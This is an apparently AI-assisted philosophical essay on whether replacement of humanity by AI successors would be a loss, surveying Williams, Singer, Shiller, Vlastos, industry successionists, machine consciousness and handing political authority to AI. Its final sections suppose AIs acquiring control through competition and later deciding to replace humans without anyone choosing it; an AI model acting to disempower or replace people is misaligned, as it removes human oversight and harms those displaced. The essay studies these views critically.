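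Jonas would have resisted replacement by AI, but it is doubtful that his argument justifies this. A lighthouse keeper fails in his responsibility if he walks out and leaves the lamp dark, but not if he hands over to a competent successor. Similarly, if human beings matter because they are capable of responsibility, they could hand over to machines that were better at it.

Jonas's work contains several answers to this. In *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966), he argued that a living thing has purposes because it must keep taking in matter to go on existing, whereas nothing is at stake for a machine. If so, machines could not be responsible for anything. But this is a reason to doubt that anyone could build the successors in the example, not a reason to regret them if somebody did. He also held that nobody may gamble with the existence of humanity, however great the possible gain. That is sensible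 when we don't know what the machines will be like, but it doesn't explain what would be missing if they turned out well.

Jonas's remaining answer is that true human beings have been here all along, with their greatness and their wretchedness. He was arguing against utopians who thought they had yet to appear. This explains why he speaks of genuine *human* life and not just of responsibility. But then the idea of man must contain something besides the capacity for responsibility that made it valuable, and he does not make clear why a responsible being without our particular weaknesses should be any less welcome in the world.

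### Loving people for their qualities

The classical scholar Gregory Vlastos found the source of this difficulty in Plato's account of love. In the *Symposium*, Socrates repeats the teaching of a wise woman called Diotima. A young man begins by loving one beautiful body. He realises that the beauty of one body is much like that of another, and comes to think little of his passion for the first. He goes on to love beautiful souls, laws and sciences, until he sees Beauty itself.

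In *The Individual as an Object of Love in Plato*, published in his *Platonic Studies* (1973), Vlastos objects that nobody on this ladder loves a whole person. The lover loves people only so far as they are good and beautiful. Since nobody consists entirely of such qualities, he never loves anybody as the individual they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same complaint about Moore. If I love a friend for certain qualities and meet someone who has slightly more of them, Moore's view implies that I should replace my friend with that person.

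People asked to welcome AI successors may feel they are being told to exchange humanity for something better. A Platonist who values people for their reason, justice and sensitivity to beauty has no ground for refusing if the machines have more of all three. Vlastos would say that valuing people for these qualities is a poor way to love them. A father does not love his son for being the best available example of boyhood, and would not exchange him for a better one.

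Plato may have noticed the problem. Soon after Socrates finishes speaking, Alcibiades arrives drunk and describes his love for Socrates, who he says is like no one else, living or dead. He praises Socrates' courage and self-control at length, but it is hard to imagine that the arrival of someone even braver would console him for losing Socrates.

A Platonist can accept all this and reply that Vlastos is talking about love, not goodness. Perhaps the father should keep his son even if another boy would do more good in the world. Similarly, the machines may still make the world better even if we are right to go on loving people more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a view built like Moore's could allow for this by giving the good things in a loved one's life more value from the lover's point of view. But Moore's strict impartialism excludes such partiality.

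Vlastos's criticism also concerns individual people, and nobody takes the father's son away if the last generation dies of old age and machines come after it. To object to that replacement on similar grounds, the father would have to love humanity itself as something particular, faults included, much as people love a country because it is theirs.

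## Benevolent rulers from another planet: Williams on loyalty to humanity

In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams (2006) defends a loyalty to the human species similar to the love people can have for their country without thinking it the best in the world. Such people would not be tempted if a better-run neighbour offered to annex it. Loyalty to humanity differs from attachment to one's own projects, because someone could feel it without having any project for later generations to finish.

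Williams imagines that aliens arrive who are benevolent, reasonable and fairly good-looking. They have run peaceful societies more successfully than we have, and have found that a species too insistent on its own ways causes trouble, so they plan to rid us, painlessly, of our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. Williams then supposes that the aliens, who know our history well, might decide that we are beyond reform and that this part of the universe will never improve until we are gone. Some humans, whom he calls collaborators, agree with the aliens, while others resist under the banner "Defend humanity". He thinks the only question left in the end is "Which side are you on?"

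### No view from the universe

Williams argues that if the universe has no point of view, human beings are neither important nor unimportant to it. Renaissance humanists thought human beings splendid and Luther thought them wretched, but both assumed that our condition had cosmic importance because it mattered to God. Bertrand Russell was an atheist, yet he wrote about the vastness of space as if the universe had judged human beings and found them insignificant. Williams thinks this is confused, because there is no such judgment.

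We can still be important from our own point of view. When we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we send help without first asking how intelligent or self-aware they are. Williams takes this to show that "it's a human being" is a reason by itself. Someone can act on that reason because humans are more important to us than other creatures are, without believing that humans are more important in an absolute sense.

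A collaborator might answer that reason or self-awareness is what matters, and that the aliens have more of both. Williams asks why those qualities should count if being human does not. If they count because we value them, we value human beings too. If they count because the world is simply better for containing them, the collaborator is again imagining that our favourite qualities are "being cheered on by the universe". When he described the lecture for the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*, Williams also accused his opponents of trying "to project human attitudes onto the universe".

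The aliens have a point of view, and Williams allows that we might respect it and even share some moral principles with them. But those principles might support only a non-aggression pact. He adds that collaborators who distrust every special concern for humans could not rule out that their own reluctance to be removed was just another prejudice. This warning about where their view may lead does not prove the resisters right.

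Williams's argument also helps the resisters less than it seems to. He shows that people can be loyal to humanity without appealing to a cosmic ranking of importance, but they can side with the aliens without one too. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes from the College of Charleston, points out that humans who deny that humans are more important are also judging from a human point of view. A woman who sides with the aliens because she hates injustice is acting on a human value, and she need not think that it holds from a cosmic point of view.

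### The charge of speciesism

Peter Singer, the best-known critic of this loyalty, calls it speciesism. Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly used the same word against Elon Musk for siding with humans over machines. In *Animal Liberation* (1975), Singer argues that equal interests deserve equal consideration, whoever has them. A slap that a horse hardly notices may hurt a baby badly, so slapping the baby is worse. But if we hit the horse hard enough to cause as much pain, Singer sees no reason to think its pain matters less. A racist gives less weight to some people's interests because of their race, and a speciesist does the same to animals because of their species. In Singer's view, neither race nor species is morally relevant in itself.

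The usual reply is that humans can reason, speak and plan for the future. Singer accepts that such capacities can make it worse to kill one creature than another. But newborn babies lack them, people with severe brain damage may never have them, and some animals have them to some degree. Anyone who still puts every human first, rather than asking which creatures have these capacities, must be relying on species alone. Singer's argument also applies to replacement by AI. If conscious machines could suffer and plan as we do, we could not give their interests less weight just because they weren't human.

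In *What's wrong with speciesism?*, Kagan (2016) says he was long persuaded by Singer's charge that speciesism is a mere prejudice, but now thinks Singer fails to show this. Kagan also doubts that most people are speciesists. He suggests that they accept "modal personism", which gives special weight to anyone who is a person or could have been one. This would include a human whose brain damage prevented her from becoming a person. It would also include Superman, who comes from another planet, and it offers no reason to favour humans over machines that are persons.

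### Why Williams thinks this is unlike racism

Williams observes that racists rarely treat "he's black" as a sufficient reason. When someone challenges them, they make false claims about intelligence or character. People who rescue a human being don't need a reason beyond the fact that it is a human being. Savulescu objects that this difference is only contingent, since a racist could also treat race as a basic reason. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that Williams is describing how these attitudes actually work, and that a contingent fact about us can still be a deep one. That may be so, but a racist who stopped making false claims and said only "he's one of us" would be no more justified. Williams himself concedes that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite this difference.

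He also points out that oppressed people can speak for themselves, whereas other animals can neither ask for a justification nor understand one. A white man who thinks the only question about black people is how "we" should treat "them" is already prejudiced, but with animals that is the only question. This distinguishes speciesism from racism, but as Williams recognises, the distinction doesn't apply to the aliens, because they can argue back. Conscious machines could too, so in this respect preferring humans to them would be more like racism than preferring humans to cows is.

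Williams then criticises the alternative to loyalty. Utilitarians sometimes ask what an ideal observer who knew about all the world's suffering and cared about it equally would want. Williams thinks that taking on so much suffering even for a moment would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone guided by it would annihilate the planet. Singer answers that the observer would also know about the world's happiness. Grau doubts that this would be much consolation, and compares the observer to Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would not create a happy world if it required torturing one child to death. But a surgeon who felt all her patients' pain could not operate, and their pain would still be just as bad. Similarly, the observer's breaking down would not show that distant suffering matters less than suffering nearby.

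### What we would owe the gods

Julian Savulescu replied to Williams in a chapter about enhanced beings, such as people whom technology has made far more intelligent than us. He defends personism, the view that moral status depends on being a person, not on being human. He changes Williams's example so that the humans in the burning building are permanently unconscious, and thinks we would no longer mobilise every resource to save them. If so, the original example shows how much we care about persons, not about humans as such.

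Savulescu also imagines discovering that half the human population is made of silicon instead of carbon. He expects we would hardly mind, and concludes that species is arbitrary, because it depends only on genes or on which creatures can interbreed. *In Defense of the ‘Human Prejudice’* (Grau and Patrone, 2013) replies that Williams was not using "human being" as a biologist would. Grau says our silicon neighbours would still be human in the everyday sense.

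Savulescu's view has consequences that Williams would have expected. In passages that Grau quotes, Savulescu says that on his version of personism "smarter people DO have more of a right to live", and that we might have reason to create vastly superior lives "rather than continue the human line". He thinks people may still resist aliens who try to kill them, because self-interest can give them a reason to resist even when morality doesn't. Grau objects that the challenge was to find a moral reason. Self-interest also gives a contented last generation no reason to object to its successors, because nobody is threatening its members.

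Singer answers Williams's question by saying that he is "on the side that does what is right". He finds it far-fetched that a fair judge could ever decide that removing us was the only way to prevent much greater injustice and misery, but says that we should accept the verdict if one did. Much of our resistance to that verdict may have nothing to do with loyalty. Removal suggests killing, and altering people's minds without their consent seems wrong whoever does it. To isolate loyalty, we can suppose that the aliens merely invite us to have no more children, and will settle on Earth once the last of us has died of old age. Someone who admits that the aliens would live better lives than our descendants, but would still refuse, may be loyal to humanity in Williams's sense.

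### Diamond on being human

Cora Diamond gives a fuller account of this loyalty. In *Eating Meat and Eating People* (1978), she points out that we do not eat our dead, even when they die in accidents and their flesh would be good to eat. Interests and the ability to reason can't explain this practice, because a corpse has neither. Diamond thinks we learn what a human being is partly by learning that people have names and funerals and are not food, rather than by first learning it from biology and then working out how to treat them.

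Diamond answers Singer's argument about brain damage by saying that someone born with a severe mental disability still has a human life to lead, and that we can see that person's misfortune as one that might have been ours. In *Humanism* (2019), Kieran Setiya also argues that being human is ethically relevant and that people with such disabilities have the same worth as anyone else. Diamond returned to Williams's essay in *Bernard Williams on the Human Prejudice* (2018) because she thought readers had misunderstood it.

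Diamond's examples explain why "she's a human being" can be more than a remark about chromosomes. But the examples, such as burying our dead, concern people who are alive or once were, and they do not show that there must always be more people. Her account may also include some machines. If what matters is a shared life, we might come to call machines "one of us" if they had grown up in human families and mourned at human funerals. Minds that could copy themselves and never had a childhood would be much harder to include.

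### Does loyalty justify the preference?

If you can save either your brother or two strangers from drowning, most people think you may save your brother. But if the one person is a stranger who merely shares your skin colour, that is no excuse for letting the two drown. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) give this example in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* and conclude that an attachment justifies partiality only if it is valuable in some way. A feeling of loyalty is not enough to justify partiality, because racists have that feeling too.

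Pugh and colleagues suggest that a shared history could make belonging to humanity valuable. Over many thousands of years, humans developed language, culture and the other capacities that make them persons, and no other species took part in that. Suppose a human and a kind extraterrestrial are trapped in a burning building, and you can save only one. If both are persons, it seems plausible that you may choose the human. But if the human is permanently unconscious, Pugh and colleagues think you must save the extraterrestrial.

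Shared history is a better reason than shared chromosomes, but it has similar risks. People have used the histories of nations and ethnic groups to excuse a great deal of cruelty. Outsiders can also come to share a history. Machines that learned from human books and worked beside humans for centuries would share part of ours, though not the part in which we became persons. Pugh and colleagues offer the idea tentatively, and note that John Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, whose accounts of partiality they draw on, doubt that partiality extends to humanity.

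Williams would probably say that the demand for further justification has to stop somewhere. Singer stops at suffering, and Williams sees no reason not to stop at human beings. But people who disagree about nearly everything else accept that agony is bad for whoever feels it, including an alien, while not all of them would accept that a stranger matters more than an alien because the stranger is human. Loyalty may still be reasonable without that agreement, just as a man may be right to save his brother although nobody else has the same reason to. In that case, only those who have the relevant relationship are justified in their preference, and only so far as that relationship is worth having.

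### How much harm loyalty allows

Williams does not think loyalty to humanity excuses cruelty to outsiders. He says that sympathy for animals is part of being humane, and that critics of speciesism are often right about particular policies. Jeff McMahan, whom Pugh and colleagues cite, thinks that even if species membership were valuable, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for humans than for others. Pugh and colleagues suggest that partiality might apply only after we have met our duties to all persons. On this view, a man may leave his savings to his sister, but he may not rob a stranger to increase them.

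If loyalty gives human welfare some extra weight, whether replacement is worse from a human point of view depends on how much. In the earlier example, a human life was worth 50 units and a machine life 70. With equal numbers of humans and machines, each unit of human welfare would have to count for more than 1.4 units of machine welfare to make replacement worse. If "marginally more" means a tenth more, a human life counts as 55, which is not enough. If there were ten machines for every human, the weight would have to exceed 14, and loyalty that strong would let us sacrifice fourteen machines to save one equally happy human.

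Loyalty can more easily justify not building the machines than harming them. On the person-affecting view, even a weak loyalty could be enough reason to keep the world for humans, but on the total view, the happiness the machines would have had would outweigh it. Once the machines exist, loyalty would not excuse destroying them unless they attacked us.

### A loss to us, or a loss?

The death of the old dog Jessie would be a loss to her family but not to a neighbour, who could feel sorry for them without missing her. In the same way, an alien could feel sorry for humans who dreaded the end of their species. But if the last humans died content, the alien would have nobody to feel sorry for, and our loyalty to humanity would give it no reason to regret our extinction.

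Williams's general theory of reasons supports this conclusion. Grau explains that, for Williams, people have a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from motives they already have. If that is also true of reasons for regret, an alien who loved music might have a reason to regret our end, but because of our music, not out of loyalty to us. A last generation that had lost its loyalty to humanity would also have no reason to regret its own end, unless some other motive could lead it back to caring.

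We can test whether people's repugnance rests on loyalty alone by removing humans from the case. Suppose astronomers discover that a distant planet once had a civilisation with its own music and jokes. Its people stopped having children and died content a billion years ago, and nothing followed them. We share no history with them, so someone whose repugnance rested only on loyalty to humanity should be unmoved. But many people would probably think that something worth having had disappeared. If so, they think the end of a civilisation can be a loss, and not just to its members, and an alien could think the same about ours.

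Williams can accept that judgement without giving the universe a point of view. When we call a fish's pain bad, we judge from a human perspective without meaning that the pain is bad for humans. Similarly, humans can regret the end of the alien civilisation for the civilisation's own sake. But that regret needs a basis other than loyalty, such as the happiness that ended or the final value of the culture. Williams also approves of a story by Nietzsche in which some clever creatures on a planet invent knowledge and then die, their star goes out, and it is as though nothing had happened. But people who find an empty universe repugnant usually think that something very bad would have happened, even if nobody were left to recognise it.

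Replacement may be different, because people can grieve that their own kind has gone without thinking that the world has become worse. Loyalty can justify that grief if belonging to humanity is valuable in the way that belonging to a family is, and the machines would not be making a mistake if they did not share the grief.

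## Proposals that AI should succeed humanity

Some people now seriously defend the position of Williams's imagined collaborators. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues that once we can build artificial minds whose lives go much better than ours, we should let our species die out and leave the planet's resources to them. Setting out his argument in steps shows which of them an opponent has to reject.

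1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness, emotion, creativity and whatever free will we have.
2. We could design these minds without the flaws that make human lives worse, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy, so their lives could be much better than ours.
3. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and they would produce more welfare if we spent them on such minds instead of on humans.
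4. When a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make the lives of later generations go much better, we ought to make it, even if it changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could end at a low cost to the people then alive.
6. So once we can build such minds, we should bring humanity to an end and use its resources to create and sustain them.

Shiller does not want anyone to die early or to give up having children against their will. Humanity could end with a single childless generation, or gradually, with each generation much smaller than the last. He thinks the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have their "artificial progeny" for company. He claims that replacing ourselves would be the "good and decent" thing to do, but leaves open whether refusing would be wrong.

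These concessions make it unlikely that humanity would end. If 99% of eight billion people chose to have no children, the other 80 million could keep the species going indefinitely. Without coercion, Shiller's proposal would probably lead to a world with a small human minority.

### Do we owe the future better creatures?

Shiller calls the fourth step the Future Beneficence Principle. He defends it by comparing it with a principle few people would reject, that we should not benefit ourselves by doing far greater harm to future generations. For example, it would be wrong to keep warming the planet for profit, even though our policies also affect who will be born. We can seldom raise or lower the welfare of any particular person in the far future, so Shiller thinks the principle must really be that we should not choose a worse-off population over a better-off one. He sees no good reason to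 apply it when we would gain from the worse choice but not when the better choice would require a sacrifice from us.

He also argues that most large policies will both help and harm people in the far future. If the harms counted against a policy and the benefits did not count in its favour, we could hardly do anything.

The two principles are easier to separate than Shiller suggests. A warmer climate will flood the homes of whoever lives on the coast in 2200, and those people can object to the flood even if they would not have existed without it. If we fail to build happier creatures, nobody suffers a loss like that, and the creatures never exist to object. We can also justify a railway that will kill a few future passengers without assuming that we have a reason to create happier beings, because nearly every passenger gains more from the railway than they lose from the small risk of an accident.

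Shiller says that we should choose to have artificial children instead of natural ones, and that it is morally irrelevant that they would be made of silicon. Clare's case supports him, because most people think she should wait two months and have the child who will live longer. But either child would be hers, and Shiller's opponents may doubt that machines would be our children in any sense that matters.

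### Useful flaws and a token human population

One of three objections Shiller considers is that our lives would be shallower without our imperfections. He grants that a life in which we always got what we wanted might be happy but meaningless. He replies that designers could give machines whatever imperfections a good life requires, such as mortality, or insecurities that usually make their search for romantic love fail. It would be remarkable luck if evolution had given humans just the right amount of misery, and we don't behave as if it had. Parents, for example, don't teach their children to manage money badly so that being solvent later will mean more to them.

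This reply shows that machines could have any flaw we have, but not that it would be decent to give them one. A father who deliberately made his daughter insecure, so that love would mean more to her when she found it, would deserve serious blame, and designers who gave machines our flaws would be in a similar position.

Others would rather improve human beings than replace them, but Shiller expects it to be easier to design a good mind from scratch than to repair ours, since our bodies did not evolve to be easy to fix and our characters depend on complex interactions between genes and environment. Even perfected humans would need food and space, and agriculture already covers much of the Earth's surface. These are predictions about technology, however, and Shiller does not estimate how much energy machines would need to live as richly as people. They might need much less than we do, or much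 more.

The last objection is that humans add to the world's diversity, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller answers that artificial creatures could vary far more than humans, who mostly share one physiology and similar interests, and that humanity has greatly harmed the diversity of nature. He also doubts that it is fair to create beings who will be worse off just to make the world more varied. He suggests keeping a "token number" of humans in small communities, because a species with billions of members probably adds no more to diversity than one with a few thousand.

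The last two replies conflict. If it is unfair to create worse-off beings for the sake of variety, it is also unfair to create children in the token communities, since their lives would by assumption go worse than those of the machines around them. Perhaps these children would have no complaint as long as their lives were worth living, but the same would then be true of the billions of humans whom Shiller wants to do without.

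### Where Shiller lets a sceptic leave

Shiller accepts that some readers will find his conclusion so hard to believe that they treat the argument as a *reductio*, showing that one of its premises must be false. He thinks it about as plausible that we should also replace all animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much, and this will strengthen some readers' suspicion. But he asks these readers to say which premise they reject, and suggests three possibilities.

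A sceptic can deny that anyone could create artificial minds, or that we could ever know that someone had. Shiller calls this scepticism "very reasonable", especially about whether we could know, but warns that it does not answer the moral question. Someone who opposes replacement only because they believe machines cannot be conscious would have to support it if scientists showed otherwise.

A sceptic can also say that humans have a value that machines could not easily replace, but Shiller finds it hard to see what this could be. Machines could not be natural in the sense of being produced by undirected forces, but he thinks it is *ad hoc* to treat naturalness as a great virtue. He doesn't discuss Cohen's view that we can reasonably refuse to exchange a valuable thing for a better one. That view does not require the original to have any quality that its replacement lacks.

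The remaining option is to say that we owe little to future generations, which Shiller considers an extreme view that few people hold. But a sceptic can believe that we have strong duties to whoever will exist and still deny that we should create better-off creatures in place of human beings.

### Who holds such views now

Shiller argues from welfare, but people in the technology industry have often reached similar conclusions from ideas about evolution. In his book *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes an argument he witnessed between Larry Page and Elon Musk. According to Tegmark, Page thought that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that things would almost certainly go well if we let digital minds be free. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) dates the argument, in which Page accused Musk of speciesism,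 to 2015.

Musk's view may have changed. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces a post from 5 October 2026 in which Musk called spreading superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further role. Many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace humans. The comparison does suggest this, but he did not say that humans should disappear.

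Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, as saying that "succession to AI is inevitable", that machines may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist. But even if succession is inevitable and resistance futile, resisting may not be wrong, just as doctors are right to postpone death although everyone eventually dies.

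Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks this sense of inevitability is widespread in the industry. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, he described a "silent consensus" that machines will displace humans as the driving force in society. He said people share this view because they believe the displacement is inevitable, not because they think it would be good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy." He argued that someone who held this view five or ten years ago, if told what AI can do today, would probably have expected far more unemployment than there is. He conceded that he might still be proved wrong.

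Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, argues that succession could be good. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium at the New York Academy of Sciences about what he calls a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. In his talk, he contrasted "the cosmic questions" with questions that would tie our moral aspirations to "23 chromosomes" forever. Vox paraphrases him as saying that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humanity is like a torch that carries its flame. On his view, if AI could carry the flame further and have forms of bliss we cannot imagine, perhaps we should let it.

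At the symposium, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. Some attendees hoped to merge with machines rather than be replaced by them. A researcher from one of the major AI companies said he did not mind if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

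It is hard to say how common such views are. Vox denies that they are fringe and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium, but an audience that came to hear about worthy successors is no guide to opinion in the industry. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, reports that the author David A. Price calls technologists who take this attitude "cheerful apocalyptics". Torres claims that practically none of the world's 8.3 billion people want digital beings to take over. Most people probably don't, but nobody seems to have asked them.

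The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio thinks people like Page and Sutton are "playing dice with humanity's future". In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says it should be a crime to try to build AI systems that could overpower us and are designed to be self-interested. Bengio is objecting to the risk, and someone could share his objection while agreeing with Faggella about what a good successor would be worth.

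*The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers a psychological explanation of these views. It is painful to work on a technology that one believes might end humanity, and less painful if one can see that end as desirable, heroic or inevitable. Like the debunking explanations of repugnance at replacement, this may explain why people hold the view without showing that Shiller is mistaken.

### If the successors feel nothing

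Shiller's and Faggella's cases both depend on the machines being conscious. If the machines wrote novels, proved theorems and told one another that they were happy, but had no experiences, their lives would contain no welfare of the kind Shiller has in mind. Replacing humanity with them would then be no better than leaving the planet to the insects, and what Faggella calls the flame would have gone out.

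Other arguments for succession do not depend so clearly on AI being conscious. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, wants to further the universe's tendency towards increasingly intelligent systems, and has written that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". An unconscious machine could be better than any human at solving problems, and in that sense more intelligent. But Verdon would then need to explain why solving problems is good when nobody benefits from the solutions or is even aware of them.

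Shiller suggests in a footnote that if artificial parts can do what neurons do, we could build creatures that act just as we do, and we would feel considerable pressure to think that they have experiences too. We already attribute experiences to other animals because they behave as we do and have similar cognitive processes. Shiller doesn't claim to prove that machines can be conscious.

The comparison with animals is weaker for machines that learn from human writing. Unlike a dog, a chatbot has learned from millions of descriptions of pain, so it could produce a convincing one whether or not it felt anything. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem. It makes such a machine's statements about its feelings poor evidence that it has any.

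Some researchers therefore look at how a system works instead of the text it produces. In 2023, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and seventeen colleagues derived fourteen indicators of consciousness from scientific theories. According to one of these theories, a mind is conscious when many specialised processes share information through a common "workspace". The group judged that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building a system that had the indicators.

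"Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence" (2023) lists fourteen indicators of consciousness. It adopts the working hypothesis that the right computations are enough for consciousness, in which case a machine could be conscious without any living tissue. The neuroscientist Anil Seth doubts this and suggests that consciousness may depend on being alive. If he is right, a machine could have all fourteen indicators and feel nothing. No experiment has settled the question, and better AI will not necessarily settle it.

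We can see how much this uncertainty matters by returning to the earlier example, in which a human life was worth 50 units and a machine life 70. Let *p* be the probability that the machines are conscious, and suppose that if they are not, their lives are worth 0. With equal numbers of humans and machines, replacement has the higher expected value only if

70*p* > 50,

which requires *p* to be greater than about 71%. But if ten machines could exist for every human, the condition becomes 700*p* > 50, and *p* need only exceed about 7%. Someone who tried to maximise expected welfare would then replace humanity even if it was 90% likely that nobody would feel anything ever again.

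Many people will think this discredits the method, because it treats humanity as a stake in a bet. But even those who accept the method have a reason to wait. If the Earth will remain habitable for a billion years, postponing replacement by a thousand years uses up only a millionth of the time available. A small chance of learning whether machines are conscious would be worth that delay. Waiting would also give us time to find out whether conscious machines would be happy or miserable. It would be pointless only if we could never learn more about either question, and in that case the sceptic could always take Shiller's first exit.

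### Would humanity have survived?

The researcher who thought the human spirit would live on in machines was suggesting that replacement might not be the end of humanity. The economist Robin Hanson defends a more developed version of this idea, arguing that AIs would be our descendants because our civilisation will have made them and they will have inherited much of our culture. He adds that our biological descendants would eventually become very different from us too, so it is unreasonable to welcome them but reject machines just for being strange.

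Hanson's claim may give us a reason to care about the machines, as people care about a great-grandchild they will never meet. But it does not show that humanity would survive, because a population can die out and still have descendants. *Homo erectus* is extinct, even though modern humans probably descend from it.

Whether humanity would be gone depends partly on what "humanity" means. Finneron-Burns tests several definitions against imaginary cases. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can survive and reproduce but can't rebuild the population. In another, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason. In a third, everyone lives a wretched life, for instance under a totalitarian world government. In the last, conscious and cultured machines replace us.

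Finneron-Burns compares the ordinary definition of humanity, as all living humans, with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, "Earth-originating intelligent life". Toby Ord, another philosopher who writes about existential risk, similarly says that his use of "humanity" should include any new moral agents we create. Finneron-Burns herself defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. The table shows whether humanity survives on each definition.

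| Case | All living humans | Earth-originating intelligent life | Human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A couple who can't rebuild the population | Survives | Survives | Ends |
| Nobody can reason | Survives | Ends | Ends |
| Every life is wretched | Survives | Survives | Ends |
| Conscious, cultured machines replace humans | Ends | Survives | Ends |

Finneron-Burns's definition matches what many people value, but it oddly implies that humanity would go extinct if a world government made every life wretched, and would come back from extinction if rebels overthrew the government and people flourished again. It seems more natural to say that humanity existed throughout and suffered under the government. Bostrom separates the question of whether humanity survives from the question of whether people live well. His definition implies that humanity would survive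 as a small population living miserably, but he agrees that this would be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's definition also counts too many outcomes as survival, but for a different reason. If chimpanzees became intelligent long after the last human had died, Earth-originating intelligent life would exist again, but it would be strange to tell the last humans that humanity was going to recover. Machines would more plausibly count as a continuation of humanity because they would inherit our culture. Hanson's emphasis on descent captures this difference, which Bostrom's definition leaves out.

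Johann Frick, in a case that Finneron-Burns discusses, imagines that humans continue to exist but every generation starts from scratch and knows nothing of the one before. He thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would be lost, which suggests that cultural inheritance is important. Machines that studied Homer and remembered their makers would preserve what those humans had lost. If they replaced us, one could reasonably say that human civilisation had continued although the human species had not.

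Uploading is harder to classify. An upload is a mind transferred from a brain to a computer with its memories, values and consciousness intact. Finneron-Burns thinks humanity would end if uploads replaced us, just as it would if AI did. But if everyone alive chose to upload and survived the process, humanity would have ended on her definition although nobody had died. Whether people could survive uploading is a disputed question about personal identity. For example, two uploads of the same woman could not both be her.

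None of these definitions settles whether replacement would be a loss. Someone who wants there to be people who are born, grow up and die will not be reassured because a philosopher has extended the word "humanity" to computers. Finneron-Burns's narrower definition does not refute Shiller either, who already accepts that humanity would end and thinks this would be worth it.

### Giving AI authority while humans live on

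Humanity could hand control to AI without being replaced by it. In such a handover, humans go on living and having children, but AIs make many or all of the important decisions, ideally for our benefit. People often confuse this with replacement because both would end human control of the world.

Supporters of a handover tend to think of government as a service. We would let robots collect rubbish if they could do it more safely than people, and on this view we should also let AIs write laws if they were wiser and more honest than politicians. Some also see a handover as protection against tyranny. A president with an army of obedient machines could stage a coup without persuading any soldiers, but machines loyal to democracy would refuse to take part.

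The blogger Scott Alexander has supported a plan of this general kind, which he calls Plan A. Torres describes it as a future in which we willingly give all power to trustworthy, "virtuous" AIs that run a utopia for us. In an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker, Alexander wrote that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Many readers thought he was advocating human disempowerment. Torres goes further and calls him a pro-extinctionist, because people who wanted to would become digital beings and build a posthuman civilisation.

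That label seems too strong for the plan as Torres describes it. If only those who want to change do so, the others can remain human and have human children. Torres makes a better point in complaining that the plan's supporters have not thought hard enough about how the transition would unfold. Most people probably do not want AIs to run the world, and a handover that overrode their wishes would hardly be voluntary, even if it led to a utopia.

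A handover could also happen without anyone planning it. In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Ball, who is expressing his own views and not OpenAI's, imagines a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate capital better than people can. If human managers only slow the firm down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If this happened across the economy, humans would lose control of it through competition alone. Ball accepts that humans might still benefit enormously if the machines held them in high regard.

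In that case, it isn't obvious what humans could object to. According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, Ball's answer is that humans built civilisation, so the world should remain a "human conversation" even if AI joins in. The reviewer agrees that humans should remain in charge but thinks Ball never explains why this is valuable. Building something is a limited reason for controlling it forever, since a company's founder may be the wrong person to run it.

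A better answer may be that governing ourselves has value beyond the laws it produces. The members of a village choir could hire professionals who sing much better, but then they would only be an audience. Some people would give up a good deal of prosperity to keep deciding how their society should live. Others would be glad never to think about politics again, and could reasonably ask why they should accept worse government for the sake of people who enjoy governing.

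It also matters whether humans could change their minds. A woman who gives her son power of attorney can normally cancel it while she is of sound mind. If humans could take authority back from AIs in the same way, they would not really have given up control. If they could not, their survival would depend on the AIs' continuing goodwill, much as the survival of Shiller's token communities would. Even if everyone had accepted the handover, the AIs might later decide that the land and energy humans used would do more good elsewhere, and replace them without any human having chosen it.

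## The image of God: how the religious justification compares

Shiller asks humans to leave the Earth's resources to better minds, which assumes that the Earth and humanity's future are ours to give away. Judaism, Christianity and Islam have traditionally taught that both belong to God. John Locke concluded from this in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that nobody may destroy himself and everyone should help to preserve the rest of mankind, because people are the workmanship of one maker, who put them in the world for his own purposes. If Locke is right, a generation that agreed to die out would be giving away something it did not own.

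This is an objection to choosing extinction, but it does not show that humanity's absence would be bad. A tenant who knocks down his landlord's shed does wrong even if the garden looks better without it. Believers often explain why God would want humans to continue by saying that he made them in his image. The Catholic Church has recently applied this idea to AI in some detail.

### Dignity that does not depend on ability

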